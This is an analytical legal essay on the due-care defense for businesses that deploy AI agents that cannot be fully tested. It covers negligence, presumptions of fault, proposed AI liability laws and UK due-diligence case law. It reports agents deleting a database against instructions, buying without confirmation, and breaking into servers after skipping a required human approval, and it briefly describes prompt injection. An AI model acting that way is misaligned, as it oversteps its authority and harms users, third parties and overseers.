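# What a due-care defense should demand of those who deploy AI agents that cannot be fully tested

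## Negligence, presumptions of fault and agents that cannot be fully tested

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as email, databases or payments. If an agent causes harm by doing something nobody told it to do, the injured person may sue the deployer, the business that used the agent for its own purposes. The deployer may then raise a due-care defense, which succeeds if the deployer shows that it took every reasonable precaution. The court must decide what reasonable care means for a system that nobody could test in full before using it.

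Such incidents have already happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's browser agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man in Australia sent an agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took a place from someone who had booked.

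A very similar story appears as a hypothetical in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up with over 20 members of the country's legal community. A user named Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the company's servers and exposes other people's files in the process. Alice had told it to ask before any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the agent classed the break-in as high-impact, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. The working group considered the possibility that everyone involved had taken reasonable care and the harm had happened anyway, which is the hard case for a due-care defense.

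### Who stands in the chain

The agent cannot be the defendant because it is not a legal person. IMDA sorts the people and companies involved by role. The model developer trains the language model that does the planning. Tooling providers supply the tools the agent acts with, such as a link to a database or software that clicks on a web page. A system provider builds the agent out of these parts, often on another company's platform. The deployer uses the finished agent in its business, end users give it tasks, and third parties are people who are affected by its actions but have no say in them. One company can hold several roles. For example, a deployer that builds its own agent is also a system provider.

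These roles matter because each party controls different things. A developer shapes the model's general behavior but sees little of where it is used. A deployer usually cannot change the model, but it can choose the job, decide which data the agent may read, change or delete, add safeguards, and require a person to approve certain actions. IMDA's list of typical deployer mistakes includes using an agent for the wrong job and failing to monitor or test it periodically. A deployer's evidence of care should therefore mostly concern the choices it controls. A deployer that bought a finished product will have fewer choices to answer for than one that built its own.

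Companies in the chain can use contracts to settle in advance which of them pays for what. An injured stranger generally cannot enforce those contracts, and so has to rely on the law of torts, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. (Lawyers also use "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies that older body of law to AI agents; IMDA's group looked at it briefly and gave priority to contract and tort.)

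### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In common-law countries, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that was not too remote. A loss is too remote if nobody could reasonably have foreseen harm of that type.

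A claim will usually not fail just because the agent's behavior was surprising, since courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and generally ignore how it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined the theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. Some members of the group argued that because everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, anyone who deploys one has foreseen that it may behave in unexpected ways. That seems too broad, since it would make every type of harm foreseeable, and the group itself doubted that foreseeability could work without some defined type of harm. In most commercial cases the loss will be of a familiar type anyway, and the dispute will be about whether the deployer was careful enough.

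The best-known test of "careful enough" comes from an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier, hit a tanker and began to leak. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the evening before, 21 hours earlier, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. She sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Hand wrote that no general rule could settle this, because the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if it omitted a precaution for which

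B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A storm or a crowded harbor raises P, and so calls for more care. Where a precaution would only reduce the risk, the sensible comparison is between its cost and the part of the expected loss that it would have prevented. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the same factors in words, as H2O's *Breach of Duty* reproduces it: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk.

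Hand's decision is at least as useful here as his formula. The barge's owner could not always excuse the attendant's absence on the ground that he had tied the barge up properly before leaving. Other crews were constantly moving barges in the busy harbor, so it was fair to require someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the damages from the sinking. A deployer that tested its agent properly before release and then stopped watching it is in much the same position.

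Critics doubt that courts can put values on these letters for AI. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital whose AI tool finds tumors that doctors cannot see. If the precaution is for a doctor to check each finding, B is close to infinite. Without good data on failures, P is also unknown, and courts may reason in hindsight that because there was an accident, someone must have been careless. This is a good objection to any duty to verify everything an AI system does. It is much weaker against precautions that have a known price and work whatever the agent does, such as a cap on its spending.

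### Who has to prove what

Often nobody can establish exactly why an agent did what it did, and the outcome of a case may then depend on who had to prove what. Lawyers distinguish two burdens. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for a judge or jury to be able to decide it in that party's favor. A party that brings too little loses the point at once. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, which in most civil cases means showing that something is more probable than not. In an ordinary negligence case the claimant carries both burdens, which is difficult for someone injured by an agent because the deployer holds the logs, test records and settings.

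An inference can help. It is a conclusion that a jury may, but need not, draw from proven facts. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the underlying data.

A presumption is stronger because the court must apply it. California's Evidence Code section 600 defines it as an assumption that the law requires once certain other facts are established. A presumption of negligence therefore treats the defendant as careless once the claimant has shown certain facts, unless the defendant brings evidence to the contrary. How much evidence the defendant must bring depends on which burden the presumption shifts.

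Some presumptions move only the burden of producing evidence. Under Evidence Code section 604, the jury must assume the fact until the defendant introduces evidence that would support the opposite finding. The jury then weighs the evidence without the presumption. Evidence Code section 646 puts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") in this group. This doctrine applies to accidents that do not ordinarily happen unless someone was negligent. Part of its justification, as Wilkinson explains in the *Daily Journal*, is that the defendant can often get evidence of the true cause while the victim cannot. That reasoning fits agents very well, but the requirement that such accidents ordinarily involve negligence may not. If an agent can go wrong even when everyone was careful, its failure alone does not show that someone was negligent. Where the doctrine does apply, *Sanchez v. General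 Hospital* (1981), a California appeal decision, repeats an earlier court's statement that the defendant needs evidence either of some other cause or of due care "in all possible respects" in which it might have been negligent. A deployer with extensive test results but nothing on how it set the agent's permissions would have a gap in its evidence of due care.

Other presumptions move the burden of persuasion too. The California Evidence Code reserves this effect for presumptions that serve a public policy beyond deciding the case at hand, and the defendant must then prove that the presumed fact is false. Section 669 of the code comes close to a model due-care defense. It presumes a lack of due care when someone breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to a person the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this by proving that it did what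 a person of ordinary prudence, wanting to comply, might reasonably have done. American federal courts start from the weaker version. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption does not shift the burden of persuasion unless a federal statute or another of those rules provides otherwise.

Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause however careful they were, so due care is no defense. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that, as American law stands, judges who regard AI as useful to society would probably not hold its makers strictly liable.

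| Rule | Effect once the claimant has proved the facts that trigger it | Result if the evidence of care is evenly balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference of fault | The jury may find negligence but need not | Deployer wins |
| Presumption that moves the burden of producing evidence | The deployer loses unless it brings evidence of care; if it does, the presumption drops out | Deployer wins |
| Presumption that moves the burden of persuasion | The deployer must prove that it was careful | Claimant wins |
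| Strict liability | The deployer is liable | Care makes no difference |

### The refund agent

An example will help from here on. It is an invention, and so are all its figures. An online marketplace deploys an agent that handles 200,000 customer refund tasks a month. For each task the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks the refund policy. If it approves the refund, it takes the money out of the seller's balance and pays the customer. Before release the marketplace put the agent through 10,000 tests, and it did not commit a single harmful act, which here means an act outside its instructions that costs somebody else money. When it does commit one in service, the average loss is $2,000, or $200 if the marketplace caps the refunds that the agent can pay. Assume that the loss falls on a seller and that the seller can sue in negligence. (Some legal systems restrict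 claims for purely financial loss.)

In Hand's terms, the cap lowers L. Having an employee approve unusual refunds lowers P, if the employee pays attention. The 10,000 tests mainly provide information about P. They lower P or L only where they turned up a fault that someone then fixed.

### Why tests cannot cover everything

The refund agent is an untestable agent because its possible situations and actions are too many, or too changeable, for tests to cover them all. To some extent this is true of all software. Testers of ordinary programs cope by dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and trying a few from each. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and looked for the assumptions behind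 each practice. They found eight and argue that agents weaken all of them. They reasoned from documents and ran no experiments, so they can explain how a test result can fail to carry over into service, but not how often that happens.

The inputs are the most obvious difficulty. Customers describe their problems in whatever words they like, and an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" may mishandle "end my plan", an example from Rabanser and colleagues. The agent also fetches information during a task, so testers do not fully control what it will read. Two refund requests that look identical to a tester can lead it to different records and therefore to different actions.

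The length of the work also makes agents hard to test. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve one issue, and that a misunderstanding in the first step can carry through all the rest and come to light only at the end. Some failures never show in the result. The refund agent might open a stranger's account before paying the right sum to the right person, and a test that checked only the payment would pass it.

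An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, because language models choose their outputs partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes behaving the same way from run to run.

The agent also changes after the tests. The developer may replace the model, or the marketplace may rewrite its refund policy or connect a new payment tool. An agent that keeps a memory of past cases changes even if nobody modifies it. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence can then go out of date without an announced update to prompt a retest.

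Finally, some of the people who write to the agent want it to fail. A fraudster can hide instructions in a receipt, and the agent may obey them as though they came from the marketplace, an attack called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their measurements. Many developers hardly test for them either. Huo and colleagues report that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects deal with security, performance, privacy and similar requirements combined.

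More testing would help with all of this, but according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), most deployers cannot afford to cover multi-step behavior reliably. Under Hand's formula, a deployer is not negligent for omitting a precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, so no court should expect a marketplace to test everything. But the gaps in testing strengthen the case for cheap precautions, such as the refund cap, that work even if the deployer did not foresee the particular failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends that the conditions for releasing an agent depend on its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its field.

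Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing of an agent is enough, and that practitioners decide project by project. A judge therefore cannot check the marketplace's 10,000 tests against an accepted number, and will have to ask how the marketplace chose those tests and why it stopped at 10,000.

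## Where the law makes a deployer prove its care

A judge will ask how the marketplace chose its 10,000 tests only if some rule of law makes those tests relevant. As of December 2026, neither American common law nor EU legislation has a general rule that presumes a deployer careless because its agent caused harm. Deployers need evidence of care mostly because, once a claimant has enough evidence to reach a jury, a deployer with none of its own will probably lose. Several proposals would get claimants to the jury sooner, and some would make the defendant prove that it was careful. Most of these proposals target developers, and whether they cover a deployer often depends on how much of the agent it built or changed.

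### Ordinary negligence in American courts

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It applies to deployers too, since the duty of reasonable care covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. The claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless. Much of the evidence comes from the defendant's own files, which American procedure lets claimants demand before trial.

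In one of the early suits against AI companies, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google. A jury could well judge a company more harshly for abandoning a testing plan than for carrying out a modest one. So far these suits have produced few rulings on what care requires. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let the claims go ahead, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

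A claimant who has lost only money may fail before a court considers the deployer's precautions. American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. Under current doctrine, nobody owed the consumer a duty of care, so nobody is liable in negligence. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Developers would owe that duty, and others in the supply chain might owe a narrower version.

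*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some precedent for this. New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had committed fraud, although the victims' losses were purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a special risk because of his past behavior. Ramakrishnan draws the parallel with developers, but it fits deployers at least as well, because the marketplace supervises its agent from day to day. If last month's logs showed the agent paying claims for orders that never existed, the marketplace would be in much the same position as the bank.

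### When the accident itself is evidence

Claimants who cannot find direct evidence of carelessness may turn to *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. American courts use two versions of the test. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. A deployer can often answer that the developer controlled the model. Under the Restatement (Third), the accident must be a type that ordinarily happens because some class of actors was negligent, and the defendant must belong to that class.

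Ramakrishnan prefers the newer version for foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on, because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless. For deployers, the difficulty with the newer version is deciding whose negligence an accident is evidence of. A jury would learn almost nothing about the marketplace from one wrong refund of $2,000, but it would learn a good deal from a thousand identical ones in a week, because a deployer that was watching would have stopped them.

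Ramakrishnan also proposes a new rule, the "behavioral malfunction doctrine". Product liability law in many American states already has something similar: a claimant can reach the jury by showing that a product clearly malfunctioned, without identifying the defect. Ramakrishnan would bring the idea into negligence law. The claimant would begin by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, and courts could define this by asking any of the following:

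- Would the behavior have been a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it?
- Did it violate a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties?
- Did it go against the developer's own specific intentions for the model?

Ramakrishnan would also accept leaving "malfunction" undefined at first, as American courts largely did with "defect". The agent in IMDA's example that broke into a cloud company's servers to book a class malfunctioned under any of these definitions. The choice of definition matters a lot, though, for a refund agent that pays on a forged receipt. That agent has not committed a crime, just as a clerk who fell for the same forgery would not have. But every harmful act in the refund example is defined as outside the agent's instructions, so a court that looked to the builder's intentions would find a malfunction every time.

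A claimant who has shown a malfunction needs no expert witness or other further evidence that the defendant was careless, but must still prove injury and causation. Ramakrishnan expects that people with such strong facts would usually find evidence of negligence eventually. But having to search for it costs money and makes the outcome less certain, which lowers what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing. Experts are also hard to find, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access.

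The defendant can then deny that there was a malfunction, or show what precautions it took. In the basic version of the doctrine, the jury weighs that evidence and the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant. In a stronger version, which would be a full presumption of negligence with a due-care defense, the judge tells the jury to find for the claimant unless the defendant proves that it was probably not negligent. Ramakrishnan thinks the basic version would already solve most of the problem.

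The argument for the doctrine is that an egregious malfunction is strong evidence of negligence, because the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This reasoning is harder to apply to a deployer that bought a finished agent and never had access to the model. It also faces the same objection as *res ipsa loquitur*, that an agent can fail despite everyone's care. The argument is stronger against a deployer when the deployer's own safeguards should have contained the malfunction. If the refund agent pays $50,000 on a $40 order, the obvious question is why the marketplace let it make payments that large.

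*Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (Hiller and Sewell, 2025) proposes that courts presume a malfunction when an advanced AI system is opaque and makes consequential decisions about individuals. The presumption would depend on the kind of system and its use, not on what the system did in the particular case. Developers or vendors would have the right to rebut it. The paper applies the idea to an employment discrimination case involving AI.

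Their presumption is easier to trigger than Ramakrishnan's but probably narrower in scope, since a decision about a refund is rarely as consequential as a decision about a job. It also calls for different evidence, because Hiller and Sewell would place the duty to explain a decision on whoever is best able to explain it. A deployer can show its tests, permissions and logs, but often cannot say why a language model chose one action over another. A claimant suing in negligence would still have to connect a malfunction to someone's lack of care. Both ideas are scholars' proposals, which courts are free to ignore.

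### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant, so it plainly covers deployers. In such a suit, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff," according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

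The best-known attempt at this excuse was Air Canada's. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, cites the case and adds that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such an argument, so the bill mostly bars a defense that had not yet worked. American courts might not treat deployers as the tribunal treated Air Canada. Ramakrishnan doubts that contract or agency law makes a business responsible for an offer that its malfunctioning customer-service model invents.

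TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI system, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. The Senate then amended it in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defenses and evidence, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defense, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show that someone else was partly at fault.

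AB 316 therefore creates no presumption of negligence. The claimant must still prove every element of the case, and the deployer can still answer that it was careful. If the refund agent empties a seller's balance, the marketplace cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can show that it capped refunds, required approval for unusual ones and checked the logs every day. It can also argue that the fraudster or the developer should bear part of the blame. The line is less clear when a deployer argues that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The statute allows evidence on foreseeability, but this argument can sound very like the defense it forbids. A deployer would be wise to build its case on its own conduct and say little about the agent's independence.

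### The European Union

EU lawmakers have gone further than American ones, but mainly against manufacturers. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires.

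A business that only uses an agent cannot be a defendant under the directive. If it builds the agent, even solely for its own use, the directive treats it as a manufacturer and it can be a defendant. The same applies if it substantially modifies another company's product outside that company's control and puts the result into service. A marketplace that built its refund agent around a purchased language model would therefore be the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer would be the manufacturer of a component. It is less certain whether a marketplace that bought a finished agent and connected it to a payment system would count as a manufacturer. That may depend largely on whether the agent's maker had foreseen that use when it assessed the risks.

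The directive would not help the seller in the refund example. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes professional data and property used exclusively for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, such as the seller's emptied balance, is not enough, so a customer whose family photos an agent deleted would have a better claim.

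Where the directive does apply, the manufacturer's records become very important. The claimant initially bears the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask for relevant evidence the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account.

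Article 10 then gives the claimant several presumptions. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court must presume the causal link. If the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, for example because the technology is so complex, the court must presume whichever of them the claimant has shown to be likely. This last rule fits AI agents well. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

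Proof of care is not enough to rebut them, though, because a manufacturer can take every reasonable precaution and still produce an unsafe agent. The nearest thing to a due-care defense is in Article 11, which lets the manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the particular manufacturer knew or could afford to find out. The relevant period extends for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance by updating it. Member states may exclude the defense under certain conditions.

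This standard is demanding for an agent that cannot be fully tested. The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect that caused the harm, and it is not enough to show that nobody could have tested everything. Agents' weakness to prompt injection, for example, is already known.

The EU had planned a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have reached mere deployers. The European Commission's proposal of September 2022 dealt with claims based on fault. Its central presumption concerned causation, so the claimant would still have had to prove fault by showing that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage. A deployer of a high-risk system might have breached that duty by ignoring the instructions for use or failing to monitor the system. The claimant would also have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. If the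 breach had probably influenced that output, the court would have presumed a causal link between them, which the defendant could have rebutted. The court would have presumed the breach itself only if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Each member state's own law therefore still governs claims against mere deployers, and it usually requires the claimant to prove fault.

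### Two bills in Congress

Existing federal hacking law is poorly suited to agents that break into computers without instructions. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not look to the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thought this knowledge might be easier to prove than it seems. In his view, only the first company whose agent broke into a computer this way could say it had not known this was possible.

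The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy presented on October 1, 2026, would amend that law and make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill's "operators" are roughly the same as deployers.

Press accounts differ on what would make developers and operators liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which describes the bill as Hawley had outlined it beforehand, reports that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards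 in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. On the second account, the operator's test is considerably more lenient than the developer's, which is close to ordinary negligence.

Neither account mentions a presumption, so the prosecutor or claimant would probably have to prove the case. A recklessness test would pose little risk to a deployer with sensible precautions, but it might pose more to one that gave an agent free access to the internet, with no limits or monitoring, after several well-publicized break-ins. The bill would not cover the refund agent's wrong payments because they involve no hacking.

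The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, treats AI systems as products. It starts with the developer, who would be liable for negligent design, inadequate warnings or breach of an express warranty. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if it had exercised "all possible care". In a negligent design claim, the court could infer a defect from the accident alone if defects ordinarily cause such accidents and nothing else fully explained this one.

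A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated and that alters, for example, the system's purpose, function or design. Changes that only reduce risk do not count, so the marketplace could add a refund cap without becoming liable as a developer.

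A deployer that has done neither can ask the court to dismiss it from the suit, provided that the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. But if the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer. That includes strict liability, so a deployer could lose even if its precautions were faultless. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but would probably recover little if the developer is bankrupt. Under this bill, then, choosing a solvent developer that American courts can reach would be one of a deployer's most valuable precautions.

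The bill covers financial injury, which might help the seller in the refund example. However, only individuals seem able to bring private suits, so a seller that trades as a company might have to rely on an attorney general. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and a state-law claim that a deployer monitored its agent badly would probably survive. Deployers have a reason to keep good records now, because the bill would apply to any suit begun on or after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

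Other proposals focus on developers. The CLAIM Act, for example, would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### The routes compared

| Route | Does it reach deployers? | Trigger | Burden | Role of due care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence (US) | Yes | Harm and evidence of carelessness | Claimant proves negligence | Defeats the claim |
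| *Res ipsa loquitur* (US) | Yes, if the accident points to the deployer's negligence | An accident that ordinarily involves negligence | Claimant keeps the burden of persuasion; in California the defendant must produce evidence | Answers the inference |
| Malfunction doctrine (proposal) | Mainly developers | Clearly flawed behavior | Claimant keeps the burden of persuasion; the stronger version shifts it to the defendant | Evidence for the jury; a full defense in the stronger version |
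| Presumption of AI malfunction (proposal) | Mainly developers and vendors | An advanced, opaque system makes consequential decisions about individuals | Defendant rebuts the malfunction | Limited; an explanation of the decision matters more |
| AB 316 (California) | Yes | A suit over harm allegedly caused by AI | Unchanged | Still available, unlike the defense that the AI acted autonomously |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Only if they built or substantially modified the agent | A defect and a covered type of harm | Claimant proves the defect, with help from rebuttable presumptions | No defense, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |
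| AI Liability Directive (EU, withdrawn) | It would have | Breach of a duty of care | Claimant proves the breach; defendant rebuts its link to the output | Would have defeated the claim |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US bill) | Yes, as operators | Hacking by an agent | Apparently on the prosecutor or claimant | Strong evidence against recklessness |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | If they modify or misuse the system, or stand in for the developer | Harm from negligent design or a defective system | Claimant, with a possible inference of defect | None where liability is strict |

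## What courts have required in older due-diligence defenses

Several of these rules let a deployer argue in its defense that it took every reasonable precaution, but courts have hardly begun to decide what that means for an AI agent. They have often decided what it means for things that could not be fully inspected, including pencils, crayons, bags of potato chips and the conduct of shop assistants. British and Canadian lawyers usually call the defense "due diligence". Most of the cases were prosecutions for regulatory offenses, so they do not bind a judge hearing a negligence claim, especially not an American one. They are still a good guide because the defendant had to prove that it took care, and the judges had to decide whether the proof was sufficient.

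### Tesco's washing powder

On September 26, 1969, a pensioner named Coane went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, England, to buy Radiant washing powder. A poster in the window offered it for 2s. 11d., but every packet on the shelves cost the full 3s. 11d. The discounted packets had run out the evening before, and an assistant had refilled the shelf with full-price ones without telling the manager, Clement. That morning Clement had written "All special offers O.K." in the store's check book without looking at the shelf. The entries for earlier days that week were added only after an inspector came about Coane's complaint.

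Magistrates fined Tesco £25 for a misleading price. Section 24 of the *Trade Descriptions Act 1968* let Tesco escape conviction if it proved that the offense was due to a cause such as another person's act or default, and that Tesco itself "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid it. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Tesco had proved both.

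Tesco could show training and several levels of supervision. Clement had taken a six-day management course and a half-day course on the act. A branch inspector responsible for only six to eight stores visited every week. The inspector worked under an area controller, who had some 24 stores, and a regional director. The inspector and controller both looked at the check book. Lord Reid warned magistrates against accepting "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it". Lord Diplock required the business to design an effective system and then satisfy itself that staff were following it. He thought it fair for the business to carry the burden of proof, since it knew the facts and the prosecution did not. How much it had to do depended on the gravity of the harm and the nature of the business, and cost was a legitimate consideration.

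The Lords also held that only the diligence of the directors, and of anyone to whom the board had delegated its powers, counted as the company's own. Clement took orders from his superiors, so his lapse was not Tesco's. Hansard (1971) records an MP, Fletcher-Cooke, objecting that nobody had expected the act to let a large company escape liability by blaming one of its managers. Lord Reid answered a similar complaint by saying that Clement himself could be prosecuted.

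That part of the decision is of little use to a deployer, because an AI agent is not "another person" in law and no one can prosecute it. The decision also does not protect a business from a civil claim over its employees' mistakes. As Lord Morris noted, civil courts generally hold employers responsible for what their staff do at work. If an employee of the marketplace approves refunds without reading them, a seller who can sue in negligence can normally rely on that carelessness, however well the marketplace supervised the employee.

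The standard for the system does carry over. Lord Diplock added that if a business cannot identify whose act caused the offense, its way of allocating precautions is defective. By the same reasoning, the marketplace should be able to tell from its records whether a wrong refund came from the model, an error in the refund policy or a careless approval.

### The corner shop's refusals book

The magistrates in Tesco's case found that the company had enforced its system as far as was reasonably practicable. A corner shop in Croydon also had a system, but there was little good evidence that staff followed it. In November 2008, two 15-year-olds working with the local authority bought a utility knife there without being asked their age. The shop pointed to its signs, its staff training and a book in which staff were supposed to record every refused sale. It had traded for about 35 years with an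 unblemished record.

The evidence was weak. One assistant estimated that she refused a sale about once a day, yet the book had only one entry by her, so about 20 were missing. None of the entries described the customer, though the book was partly meant for that. The director looked at the book each evening and had noticed mistakes several times, but he relied on his staff's common sense. He kept no training records. He also regarded a utility knife with a retractable blade as a tool, not a knife, as did at least one of his assistants.

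In *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Crown Court was "just persuaded" by the due-diligence defense. The High Court held that no reasonable court could have acquitted on the Crown Court's findings, and ordered a conviction. It treated precautions and diligence as separate requirements. A business must put reasonable measures in place, then make sure that it maintains them, that staff follow them and that they remain adequate for the risk.

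The shop lost despite its 35-year clean record, but two other remarks in the judgment help defendants. A business has to take all reasonable precautions but not every possible one. Adding a precaution after the event does not by itself defeat the defense, which should reassure a deployer that wants to fix its agent quickly after an accident.

### Pencils, crayons and potato chips

A shop can supervise its staff but cannot examine the paint on every pencil it sells, so courts have had to decide how much checking is enough. Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases* summarizes several of these decisions.

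In *Garrett v Boots* (1980), the retailer Boots had sold pencils containing too much heavy metal. It had told its suppliers about the safety regulations and made compliance a condition of their contracts. The court held that a retailer of that size should also have tested some pencils at random, though a village shop might not have had to. The court accepted that random tests might have missed the problem, but Boots still lost because it had omitted a reasonable precaution. In an ordinary negligence case, by contrast, a claimant must show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm.

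In *Rotherham v Raysun* (1988), an importer had tested its goods, but very little. Once a year, Raysun imported 84,000 to 120,000 packets of crayons from Hong Kong and had one packet analyzed, with a satisfactory result. It had also asked its agents to pass on any unfavorable test reports from the manufacturer, and it received none. The crayons were falsely labeled "poisonless". The court rejected the defense because one packet was too small a sample for so large a consignment, and because the lack of unfavorable reports did not show that anyone had tested anything.

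A deployer that tells its model supplier "let us know if you find a problem" is also relying on silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. The deployer needs to know which tests the supplier ran and what the results were.

Even a larger sample may be too small. In *P&M Supplies v Devon* (1991), an importer of toys with detachable eyes had inspected 114 toys from a batch of 80,000 and tested 18, and a director had visited the factory in China. The court held that the company had to prove its sample was statistically adequate and had not done so. The marketplace ran 10,000 tests, far more than 18, but on this approach it would still have to justify both that number and how it chose the tests, since both affect how much the tests prove.

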